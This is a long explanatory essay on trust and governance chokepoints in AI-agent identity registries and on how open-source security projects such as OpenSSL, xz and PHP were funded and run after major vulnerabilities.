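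The operator proves that the distributor's registration is in a log of *n* entries by supplying about log₂(*n*) hashes. The hospital combines them with the entry's hash and checks that the result equals the signed root. For a log of a billion entries, the proof is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Monitors use a second kind of proof to compare checkpoints, as they do in Certificate Transparency.

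These proofs make it hard to rewrite history unnoticed, but the operator can still refuse to accept an event. A registration authority must register a key with the log before it can submit anything, so a biased operator could shut out a rival authority by refusing its key. A coerced operator could delay signing the checkpoint that would make a revocation visible. That delay would give a thief who had copied the distributor's secret key more time to use it.

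The log operator doesn't have to see who is trading with whom. An agent can attach a signed receipt from the log to its own description, and others can verify the receipt without contacting the log. This avoids the privacy problem of live certificate checks. But the receipt is optional, and without one the purchasing agent has to fetch the evidence from the log, so the operator learns that someone is interested in that distributor.

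Courtney and colleagues concede that their safeguards don't hold if the registration authority and the log operator collude, and that one company may run both. That company could forge an event and seal it with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish each root on a separate public ledger that neither party controls, so that the company can't backdate entries or replace an old checkpoint. But a false registration entered today would still get a genuine timestamp, so someone would have to notice that it was false.

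### The signing key

Misuse of the log's signing key could do more damage than misuse of any other secret in the system. According to Courtney and colleagues, if an attacker obtains the key, every record in the log becomes untrustworthy. The attacker, or a dishonest operator, could also show the hospital one version of the log and auditors another, each with a valid signature.

The draft keeps the key away from the machine that stores the log. People could discover a second version of the log by comparing the checkpoint they received with the one on the public ledger, but the draft's steps for high-assurance verification don't include that comparison. An auditor might make it once a day, but the purchasing agent probably wouldn't when ordering gloves at night.

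### The private certificate authority

ANS uses a private certificate authority (CA) because its identity certificates contain a kind of name that isn't allowed in public website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common standards, sets that rule. The private CA works under its own policy, so the Forum's limits on how long a certificate may last don't apply to it.

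Existing bodies govern only part of ANS, though GoDaddy (2026) described it in slides from April 2026 as "subject to existing governance (ICANN, IETF, CA/B)". ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, oversees the names that ANS builds on. The CA/B Forum's rules cover the server certificates, but its limits don't apply to the identity certificates, which are the new part. Rudra points out that drafts like the ANS one have no formal standing at the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force.

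When one agent calls another under ANS, the caller shows its identity certificate and the receiving agent checks that the private CA signed it. A dishonest private CA could issue a second identity certificate in the purchasing agent's name and give it to a thief. The distributor would see a valid signature and might ship the thief 2,000 boxes of gloves at the hospital's expense. It could catch the fraud only if its software also compared the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the log.

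Browser makers can't discipline a private CA by dropping it from their root programs, because it was never in them. The draft lets the registration authority run the private CA itself or leave the job to another organisation. Separating the two roles would help only if the organisation running the CA was willing to refuse the registration authority's requests.

### The federation registry

At first, ANS has a single registration authority. The project's software kit installs the root certificate of that authority's private CA on the hospital's system, so the purchasing agent can recognise identity certificates the CA has signed. The plan is for many registration authorities to coexist later. The software would then download a bundle of root certificates from a federation registry listing every compliant authority.

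Whoever runs that list could become more powerful than any single authority on it. If the operator dropped an authority, software that relied on the list would stop accepting the identity certificates of every agent registered with that authority, including agents that had done nothing wrong. The operator would have much the same power as a browser's root program.

Courtney and colleagues look to a future standards body "analogous to the CA/Browser Forum" to decide which authorities are compliant. But the Forum only writes the common rules, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. A similar body for ANS would still need someone to make that decision. The draft also leaves name allocation, fees, disputes and control of the root certificates to a later paper on governance, so it contains no procedure for a distributor to appeal the loss of its listing.

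The current specification has seven documents, which the Linux Foundation summarises as covering naming, registration and versions, DNS publication, auditing of the public log, monitoring, and authentication between agents. The summary doesn't mention federation, compliance or who decides who qualifies, although one of the documents may still contain a rule on who qualifies. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts under active development and assigns escalated decisions to the project's technical steering committee. Unless the project names another body, disputes over compliance would presumably go to that committee.

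GoDaddy representatives hold three of the committee's five seats, according to Rudra. The other members are Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats, which would limit GoDaddy to two on a committee of five. Until then, GoDaddy's representatives could outvote the other two members on whether a GoDaddy competitor meets the standard.

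### GoDaddy as author and operator

GoDaddy also runs a live registry, which opened as a production alpha on October 31, 2025, a year before the Linux Foundation launched the project. On its *Discover Verified AI Agents* page, GoDaddy offers registration, a search page and a public log hosted under its own domain. GoDaddy's public CA signs server certificates for customers who don't bring their own. The page attributes identity certificates to "the ANS private CA" without naming the organisation that runs it.

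GoDaddy automates both the domain check and the DNS records for customers who already buy their domains from it. Others have to publish the DNS records themselves. The automation is convenient, but it weakens the Gold tier, which is meant to combine evidence from the certificate system, DNS and the log. If the distributor keeps its domain with GoDaddy and uses GoDaddy's server certificate, GoDaddy runs the service behind all three checks. The distributor can restore some independence by using another CA or DNS provider.

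GoDaddy and the rest of the domain industry have a commercial reason to want agents tied to domain names. CircleID also describes DNSid, a narrower rival from Identity Digital, another domain company. That motive doesn't make the design bad, since domain names already work across company boundaries and the hospital could name all its agents under its existing domain.

The project responds to worries about GoDaddy by saying that anyone may take on any of the roles. The protocol is public, and the project provides code for running a registration authority and log. Outsiders can verify an agent without GoDaddy's permission, because the draft requires logs to allow public checks without a login. But if the agent is registered in GoDaddy's log, they still rely on that log and GoDaddy's signing keys, so GoDaddy's claim that they can verify it "without depending on us" is only partly true.

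Being allowed to run a registry also doesn't mean others will accept it. The hospital could set up its own registration authority, but the distributor's software wouldn't recognise the identity certificates it issued until someone installed the hospital's root certificate. Two companies that trade every week could arrange this between themselves, but a hospital that wanted to buy from thousands of suppliers would need a place on the shared list. The right to fill any role is therefore much more useful if the list is open on fair terms.

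### A registry with an explicit root

OpenAgenet, a Chinese project, puts more of the power in one visible place. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a network in which each trust domain (a group of participants under common rules) has a Root service. Registrars check the evidence about an agent, but Root decides whether to accept it. Root also issues the credentials that allow registrars and discovery services to operate. A discovery service with permission to list manufacturing agents would need further approval to list medical ones.

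Root is meant to share power with a committee, which can decide which registrars and discovery services to admit if a set number of its members agree. A blockchain records these decisions, and Root enforces them. A distributor complaining about a rejection would at least know which service was responsible. Root also records rejected submissions and the reasons for rejection, which the ANS log leaves out. With access to those reasons, the distributor could contest them, but it would still need a body willing to hear the appeal.

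The drawback of OpenAgenet is that it creates a stronger chokepoint than ANS. Under ANS, an agent that one registration authority turns away could in principle go to another, and discovery services can compete over how they describe and rank suppliers. Under OpenAgenet, Root also governs the shared set of tags that registrars use to label agents and discovery services use to find them. If Root removed the tag for glove suppliers, the distributor could become much harder to find, even though its identity was still valid.

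## Why was OpenSSL so poorly funded, and what changed after Heartbleed?

The registries, certificates and gateways in the glove order all depend on encryption, and much of the internet gets its encryption from OpenSSL, a free open-source library. Web servers, email servers and many devices use it for TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. Each company runs its own copy and the developers see none of the traffic, so OpenSSL isn't a chokepoint in the sense used here. But all those companies rely on the same small group of developers to keep the code safe, and they found out how small it was when the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014.

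### How Heartbleed leaked memory

TLS has an optional feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL added the feature in version 1.0.1, released in March 2012.

OpenSSL's code didn't check that a message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send five letters and give the length as 64,000. The server put the five letters in its memory, copied 64,000 characters starting from that point, and sent them back. The extra characters were whatever was stored next to the five letters, which could include passwords or the secret key behind the website's certificate. OpenSSL fixed the bug by adding a check that discards any request whose stated length is greater than its real length.

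*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because many sites fixed the problem before anyone could scan them. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were affected. The higher figure of two thirds that also circulated was only the combined market share of two server programs that use OpenSSL. Netcraft, which surveys web servers, found Heartbeat switched on at 17.5% of encrypted sites, which together used about half a million certificates.

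Durumeric and colleagues examined network traffic from four sites and found no sign of attacks before Heartbleed was announced. Attempts began within a day of the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

### One full-time developer

Steve Marquess was president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project. Shortly after the Heartbleed announcement, he wrote that OpenSSL had one full-time employee and needed half a dozen (ITPro, *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*). Donations came to about $2,000 a year, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026). The shortage went back at least to July 2004, when a developer wrote to OpenSSL's users hoping to raise enough for three months of work (*Fundraising for OpenSSL development*).

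The foundation did have other income, about €700,000 in the year before Heartbleed according to Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software*, by a developer of another web server program. Most of it came from companies paying for specific jobs, such as adding a feature or getting OpenSSL validated under FIPS, a set of US government standards that covers cryptography. Hardly any of these contracts paid for reviewing old code or managing releases.

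OpenSSL was short of developers' time as well as money. The foundation charged $250 an hour for consulting and had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Most of the developers had day jobs, and a series of short contracts was presumably a poor reason to leave one.

It's hard to know whether a bigger team would have caught Heartbleed. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had co-written the Heartbeat standard, and OpenSSL's team reviewed the code before accepting it. The code was then public for two years, and companies with large security teams missed the bug too. More reviewers would have improved the odds of catching it, but we can't estimate by how much from a single bug.

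### The free-rider problem in numbers

Marquess thought the money should come from the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily and gave nothing back. Economists call such users free riders. A company can be a free rider without being careless or mean, as we can see from some made-up but plausible numbers.

Suppose six OpenSSL developers cost $200,000 a year each, or $1.2 million in total, and their work saves 1,000 companies an average of $10,000 a year each in losses from security flaws. Together the companies save $10 million, more than eight times the cost. But a company that hired all six developers by itself would spend $1.2 million to save $10,000. If all 1,000 companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1,200 for the same saving. Any one of them would do even better by not paying, because OpenSSL is free to everyone and the other 999 payments would cover almost all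 of the work.

In general, if *n* companies each gain *b* from work that costs *c*, the problem arises when

*b* < *c* < *nb*.

In this example, each dollar spent on OpenSSL is worth about $8.33 to the whole group but less than one cent to the company that spends it, so no company has a financial reason to pay for the work alone.

A very large company, though, might gain enough to pay for everything itself. Suppose a flaw as serious as Heartbleed turns up once every ten years, and six developers would halve that rate. Hiring all six would then save a company an average of 5% of the cost of one such flaw each year, which would pay off only if a single flaw cost the company more than $24 million. For comparison, the web network Cloudflare estimated that revoking its customers' certificates after Heartbleed would cost about $400,000 a month in extra traffic, or $4.8 million if that lasted a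 year.

Most companies were probably well below $24 million. Some of the largest banks and internet companies may have been above it, but they weren't funding a team at OpenSSL either, so free riding can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that companies didn't know how much they depended on OpenSSL or how few people maintained it. Such ignorance is still common. Vlad Miricioiu works on the Open Source Pledge, which asks companies to pay the maintainers they rely on. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu says that companies willing to pay often ask whom they should pay. Some of their software contains compiled copies of other people's code that isn't on any list.

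### What companies did once the bug was public

Heartbleed removed the ignorance within days, so it makes a fairly good test of the free-rider explanation. Companies looked after their own systems first. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the bug on March 21, 2014. Google fixed its own servers the same day and told OpenSSL on April 1. After the public announcement on April 7, all of the 100 most popular sites fixed theirs within 48 hours. (Google wasn't simply a free rider here. It had paid someone to examine shared code, and everyone else benefited from what Mehta found.)

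Money for OpenSSL was slower to arrive. In the week after Heartbleed became news, about 200 people donated around $9,000 in total, most giving $5 or $10. That would have paid for 36 hours of consulting at the foundation's rate. Companies now knew about the problem, but each still had a reason to let someone else pay.

Many site owners also left their repairs unfinished. An attacker who had copied a site's secret key could still impersonate the site after the owner fixed the software. To prevent this, the owner also had to replace the key and certificate and revoke the old certificate. Durumeric and colleagues followed the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Within a month, 73% had fixed the software, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if an attacker had copied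 that key. Visitors to these sites bore much of the remaining risk and had no way of knowing about it.

The Linux Foundation raised larger sums by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a joint fund for neglected open-source projects. Linux Stans reports that the fund had raised $5.4 million within two months of Heartbleed. At the salaries assumed above, that would pay six developers for four and a half years.

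A company that stayed out of the fund would still have received the safer code, so free riding was as tempting as before. The Linux Foundation gave companies a single place to send money alongside other donors, so none had to feel it was paying for its competitors. The publicity must have helped as well, since it's embarrassing to refuse a small sum for software that has just been on the news. I don't see a way to separate these effects, but both depend on someone organising the collection while people are still paying attention.

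### From emergency money to support contracts

The Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years and for a security audit, according to OpenSSL (2023). Its first grants went to OpenSSL, OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks synchronized.

OpenSSL's developers were grateful but expected the money to run out. They tried corporate sponsorship, which helped with hardware but varied too much from year to year for them to hire anyone. Since 2020 their main income has come from support contracts. A customer gets technical help, fixes for old versions that OpenSSL no longer maintains for the public, or a FIPS certificate that it can put its own name on. The library itself is still free, but only paying customers get these services, so companies that need them can no longer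 free ride.

| When | Paid staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 1 full-time developer | Contracts for particular jobs |
| The three years of the grant | 2 full-time developers on the grant | Core Infrastructure Initiative |
| August 2023 | 8 full-time consultants | Just over 70 support contracts |
| End of 2025 | 21, at one of OpenSSL's two organisations | Support contracts |

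The last row comes from OpenSSL Corporation (2026). The corporation nearly doubled its staff in 2025 and took no donations. OpenSSL now has well over the half dozen people Marquess asked for. Its releases have also become more regular, with new versions every April and October since 2024, and users know in advance when support for each one will end.

This income has its own risks. OpenSSL Corporation reports that 86% of customers renewed, so it has to keep finding new ones to replace the other 14%. It also has to sell what customers want. Before Heartbleed, FIPS work took scarce developers away from the rest of the library. That work now helps pay their salaries, but a company that wants a FIPS certificate may not want to pay for someone to reread fifteen-year-old code.

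Audits of that kind still depend largely on grants. In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the Core Infrastructure Initiative into the new Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which describes itself as a cross-industry initiative for "sustainably securing open source" (OpenSSF, 2026). OpenSSF offers guides, courses and shared security tools, so its work is broader than paying a few maintainers. Alpha-Omega, a related fund that Microsoft and Google started in 2022, gives money directly to important projects. One of its grants paid for another audit of OpenSSL (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024).

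The workload has grown even faster than the staff. OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026). AI tools have become good at finding real flaws, and several people often report the same one. A team that was large enough in 2023 may now be too small.

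Paying maintainers doesn't get their fixes installed either. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (OpenSSF, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, in which 83% were worried about keeping up with the volume of updates and 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delay was fear that an update would break something. Nearly two months after Heartbleed was disclosed, about 3% of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable, although the fix was free and well known.

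### Two organisations for one library

Until 2024, a single management committee ran OpenSSL. OpenSSL's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024) explains that two boards replaced it. The OpenSSL Corporation mainly serves commercial users and sells the support contracts. The OpenSSL Foundation mainly serves everyone else, including academics, non-profits and independent developers. Each has ten voting members.

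Under OpenSSL's bylaws (OpenSSL, 2017), which it has revised several times since 2017, the two boards share all authority over the library "co-equally", and each can make decisions without the other. This stops paying customers from taking over the whole project through the Corporation. The arrangement is weakest when the boards seriously disagree about the library, because neither ranks above the other.

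The two sides are also unequal in practice. The Corporation's staff wrote more than two thirds of the project-funded contributions to the library. The Foundation gets much of its money from companies too. Its largest sponsor in the 2024 financial year was Bloomberg, and others included Microsoft, NetApp and Mercedes-Benz. This doesn't prove capture, but a non-commercial user who wants something large companies don't has fewer developers to call on.

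Users elect committees that advise the boards. Academics, individuals, small businesses, large businesses and other groups have separate seats, so a small business can put its case to the boards through someone it helped elect. OpenSSL's *Announcing the Results of the Business Advisory Committee Elections* (2024) lists members from Tampere University, Red Hat and Oracle. But the committees only give advice, so they don't make the boards accountable.

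### Log4Shell and xz

Heartbleed changed how OpenSSL was funded. A slide in Ericson's *State of the OpenSSL community* makes the broader claim that "Heartbleed changed the way Open Source projects are funded", but two later emergencies suggest that the change didn't reach very far beyond OpenSSL.

The first was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. If an attacker typed such text into a login form, for example, and the server logged it, Log4j would download the attacker's code and run it. This could give the attacker control of the server, whereas Heartbleed let attackers read parts of a server's memory.

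Log4j belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, which provides its projects with a name, servers and legal help but doesn't pay developers to write code. OSS Insight (2023) says that being part of Apache lets Log4j's maintainers work without worrying about money, but it also notes that Ralph Goers, the original author of Log4j 2, earns his living as an architect at another company.

The second emergency was an attack on Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, a compression tool found on almost every Linux server. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects, and the next year it sent changes to xz. Other accounts, new to the mailing list, then complained that Collin was too slow, as Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) recounts. In June 2022 Collin replied that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan seemed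 helpful, and Collin gave the account more access.

By 2023 Jia Tan was making more changes to xz than Collin, 304 against 172, according to sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*. In February 2024 Jia Tan released versions of xz that contained a hidden way into Linux servers. The attack worked through SSH, the system for remote logins, because several versions of Linux connected SSH to xz indirectly. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using too much processor time and found the cause on March 29, before most Linux systems had adopted the new versions. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan.

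Money alone might not have prevented this. Collin was short of time and unwell, and a donation wouldn't have fixed either problem. A vetted, paid second maintainer would have helped, because the attackers' plan relied on Collin needing help and having nobody else to ask. Some evidence suggests that paid maintainers are more careful in general. In a Tidelift survey, 75% of them used software to scan their code for errors, against 59% of unpaid maintainers (Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*). But Tidelift's business was paying maintainers, and well-run projects may find it easier to attract money.

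After the attack, Collin went back to working on xz almost alone. According to Linux Stans, he made 97% of the changes in 2025, and there was no sign of new funding for the project. This may be because Freund discovered the attack before it could cost companies money and frighten their customers, as Heartbleed had.

Companies have put up more money in 2026, now that AI tools are finding so many flaws. Poireault counts at least five new industry efforts in about two months. The largest, Project Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, has $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers behind it, according to ITPro's *The open source community relies on a loyal army of committed developers*. Its stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers. As with OpenSSL's support contracts, companies spend more readily when they have something to sell. A project that those customers don't use could easily miss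 out on this support.

The Open Source Pledge instead asks companies for $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. It has raised $7.2 million since it began about two years ago. That equals one year's contributions for 3,600 developers, a small fraction of the world's programmers. Outages still prompt calls for funding. After flaws in the programming language PHP took many websites offline in October 2026, Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argued for supporting such projects, as Marquess had twelve years earlier.

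### How many projects rest on one or two people?

*Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on October 20, 2026, that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people. The figure probably comes from a count that sheets.works published earlier that month, which covered 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers depend on. In 11 of them (48%), only one or two people had made at least ten changes in the year to October 7.

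Twenty-three projects is a small sample, and the person who did the count chose them. The number of changes is a rough measure of work, since one change can be a corrected comma or a month's effort. Eight of the projects had no grant or sponsorship in the public sources checked, but their developers may still be paid. SQLite, a database found on practically every phone, is one of the eight, and its developers sell commercial support.

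Larger studies also found that a few developers write most of the code in many widely used open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's third census of open-source software used more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies. In 64% of the most widely used projects, four or fewer developers had made 80% of the changes, according to Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits dans deux tiers* (2026). In the previous census, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the code added to 50 leading packages (Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*).

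Bigger teams have problems too. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern. Poor-quality contributions written with AI affect those projects most.

Support for the one-person projects depends a good deal on luck. Todd Miller has maintained sudo, which gives administrators control of a Mac or Linux computer, since the early 1990s. In February 2026 Miller posted a note asking for a sponsor, a technology news site wrote about it, and the project's budget on one donation platform reached about $61,700 a year. Denis Pushkarev maintains core-js, which Pushkarev estimates runs on about half of the thousand busiest websites. Pushkarev asked for donations and raised $57 a month. When Pushkarev went to prison for ten months in 2020 after a fatal road accident, work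 on core-js almost stopped, while downloads nearly doubled.

A project with a single maintainer can still be well looked after. Paul Eggert, a lecturer at UCLA, maintains the file that billions of phones use to work out the local time, and made 218 of the 251 changes to it in the past year. The job is small enough for one person to do in their spare time, and in September Eggert's team published Manitoba's new clock rules a month before they took effect. In 2020, Eggert asked the project's mailing list to make another contributor, Tim Parenti, the official backup. Collin had no such backup at xz when Jia Tan offered to help.

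## Why do projects with a foundation and money still run into trouble?

Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had too few paid developers. PHP, a programming language for web servers, has a foundation that pays developers and has won grants for security. Several companies set up the foundation in November 2021, when Nikita Popov, one of the few people who knew the language's core well, was leaving for other work. Even with this funding, the project didn't release a fix for a serious flaw until October 2026, though one of the foundation's developers had found signs of it in 2024.

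PHP runs about 69.7% of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to an estimate cited in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). These include WordPress sites and Magento online shops, so the website of the distributor in the glove order could easily be among them.

### From an audit to an emergency

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation got the money for it from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that funds open-source software. The audit found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

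While fixing one problem in PHP, a developer on contract to the PHP Foundation noticed another. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use, and abandons a request that reaches the limit. If PHP abandoned a request at the wrong moment, it left half-built data behind and later treated it as complete. Someone realized that an attacker might be able to exploit this, but nobody found a practical way to do it, and the team turned to problems whose effects were clearer. Work on a repair stopped and restarted for months, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

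The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported a practical way for an outsider to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on August 24. A second, related flaw could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier visitor's request, which a later request might use. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and together they became known as PHP2Shell.

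The foundation's security developers now put the repair first. They planned to publish it on October 22 and gave it to Linux distributors early under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until then. PHP's developers publish source code, but most people install PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, so a repair reaches few servers until the distributors package it.

At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online with an exaggerated severity score of 10.0. The project brought the release forward to October 21. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that it didn't publish immediately because distributors were still preparing their packages. Around 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread before it could delete the original. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, then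 released patched versions more than six hours before the agreed time. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), the foundation's security engineer points out that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than they used to.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, days before patches were released, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, though officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. The following week, decoy servers run by the AI company Perplexity recorded a successful attack, according to Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation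 of PHP flaws*.

In the most serious case, the security company Dream reported that an attacker, probably Chinese, had broken into 24 firewalls and gone deeper into a network that seemed to be affiliated with the US government. Another firm, GreyNoise, had seen six successful attacks by October 29 (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Researchers may have missed other break-ins, but the expected wave of mass attacks had not appeared. One likely reason is that attackers had to adapt the method to each kind of target.

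On November 19 PHP released fixes for 17 more flaws, seven of which also scored 9.2, according to PeRu in *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*. One of the seven bypassed the October fix, so website owners who had updated in October had to update again. Nobody had yet reported attacks using the new flaws.

### How consensus kept the flaw open

The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the security team made decisions and its lack of resources. The team had drafted several fixes. One would have broken existing websites, another would have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, and its members feared releasing the wrong fix.

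An invented example shows how consensus can favour delay even when most people want to act. Suppose three developers rank the three repairs and the option of waiting:

| Developer | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Overload risk | Change extensions | Wait | Break websites |
| Ben | Change extensions | Break websites | Wait | Overload risk |
| Chloe | Break websites | Overload risk | Wait | Change extensions |

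For each repair, two of the three developers would rather make it than wait, but the third ranks it last. If one objection is enough to block a proposal, all three repairs fail and the flaw stays open, although waiting is nobody's first or second choice.

With majority voting, any of the repairs would beat waiting by two votes to one, but no repair would beat both of the others. The repair that breaks websites would beat the one that risks overload, which would beat the one that changes extensions, which would beat the one that breaks websites, each by two to one. The winner would depend on the order of the votes, so somebody also needs the authority to set that order and close the discussion.

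Fear of blame probably encouraged waiting too. If a repair breaks thousands of websites, their owners complain to the people who released it that same day, whereas nobody complains about an open flaw that no one knows how to exploit. A majority might well have chosen to wait in 2024 for the same reason, so a different voting rule wouldn't necessarily have produced a repair that year. A fixed date for reconsidering the decision might have helped more, because tools for finding attacks improved a great deal over the next two years.

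The foundation has an interest in blaming a lack of resources, since the same post asks companies for money. Its admission about decision-making is easier to believe because it is embarrassing. The timing also supports it, since after months of stopping and starting, the team had a repair ready about ten weeks after Calif's report. The foundation's budget hadn't grown on August 11, but the developers now had an attack to deal with and could no longer treat waiting as safe.

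Money mattered once they had decided. Three developers did most of the work in PHP's core, where they had to find every place the same mistake could occur. Barnes reports that they could drop everything else because the foundation pays them full time. This seems to clash with EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026), which relays what Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's executive director, told Reuters: she is its only full-time staff member, alongside 14 contractors who mostly work part time. The two accounts can both be true if the three developers are among the few full-time contractors. Either way, the team is small for software that runs more than two thirds of those websites.

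### What PHP changed

The security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions and now encourages compromise. The foundation's leaders will also step in sooner when a case is complicated, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). That could settle who ends a discussion, but it also changes who holds power. The security team, a mix of volunteers and developers paid by the foundation, has run separately from the foundation. If the foundation's leaders settle the hard cases, the companies that fund it move a step closer to decisions about which websites a repair may break.

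The foundation had made other changes before the emergency. In May 2026 it set up an Ecosystem Security Team, with a grant from Alpha-Omega, to work alongside its existing security team. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help sort and repair reported flaws, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to strengthen code that was weak but not vulnerable. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes Scherzer's job as short-term, so the foundation will need more money to keep the post.

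The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reports Barron's view that the foundation's budget is too small. Many companies make money from PHP, including web hosts, online shops, and firms that sell repairs for versions the project no longer supports. *Die Rechnung kommt als Patch* (2026), a German blog post, argues that PHP has a business model, but that it belongs to these companies rather than to the people who fix its security holes. The OpenSSL project dealt with a similar problem by selling repairs for old versions itself, through support contracts.

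### What AI did to the workload

AI tools have made it easy to write a security report, but checking one still takes an expert's time. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) reports that the team published 15 CVEs, each a confirmed vulnerability with its own number, between July 1 and October 14. In the same period it closed 106 reports, an average of one a day, because they described something that wasn't a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report, or couldn't be reproduced.

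Daubois writes that a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm. If that held for all the closed reports, and each CVE came from one valid report, then 106 out of every 121 hours of checking, or about 88%, went on reports that didn't lead to a CVE. This is a rough estimate, not an exact rate of false alarms, because Daubois doesn't give a total for valid reports and several valid ones can lead to a single CVE.

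Not all of that time was wasted, because some closed reports describe ordinary bugs or weak spots worth fixing. The foundation hired Scherzer to work on these. But other work also needs attention. Proposed changes to PHP have nearly doubled in a year without a matching rise in contributors, and the security team still had a backlog at the time of Daubois' post.

The team uses AI to keep up. OpenAI gave it access to Daybreak Red, a restricted system for security research, which traces a reported attack through PHP's code and checks whether the damage would be as bad as the reporter thinks. It also spots reports that come from the same mistake. Earlier in 2026 the team used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to scan PHP, although the foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the memory flaw was. These donated tools are valuable, but the companies that provide them can withdraw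 access.

AI helped mostly with finding attacks and sorting reports. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. In the PHP2Shell case, more reports of the same flaw made its danger clearer but didn't make it easier to choose between a broken website and a broken extension.

Nobody had found time for some useful work, either. Sebastian Bergmann, who trains and advises PHP developers, looked for what the two October flaws had in common and turned it into a rule that a program could check: once a request is over, nothing that remains should still point to its memory. Two weeks after the October release, the check led Bergmann to another flaw, one of the seven critical flaws fixed in November. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) explains why PHP's own checks had missed this kind of mistake, even though the project has more than 20,000 test files. For example, the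 program that feeds PHP unusual inputs to look for crashes ran one request at a time, and the mistake does no harm until a second request arrives.

### Two Kubernetes projects that ran out of people

Unlike PHP, Ingress NGINX had no developers to move to the repair. It belonged to Kubernetes, a CNCF project that runs programs across many servers and restarts them when they fail. Ingress NGINX received the web requests coming into such a system and sent each one to the right program. In January 2026 the Kubernetes steering and security committees estimated that about half of all cloud-native environments (systems built in this style) used it.

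For years, only one or two people developed Ingress NGINX, working evenings and weekends, according to the retirement notice Kubernetes published in November 2025. The work was getting harder. In March 2025, Wiz disclosed a group of flaws in the software that could let an attacker take over an entire system, the worst of which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers had already announced that they would build a replacement called InGate and wind down the old project. Even that announcement attracted hardly any help, and InGate was never ready to use.

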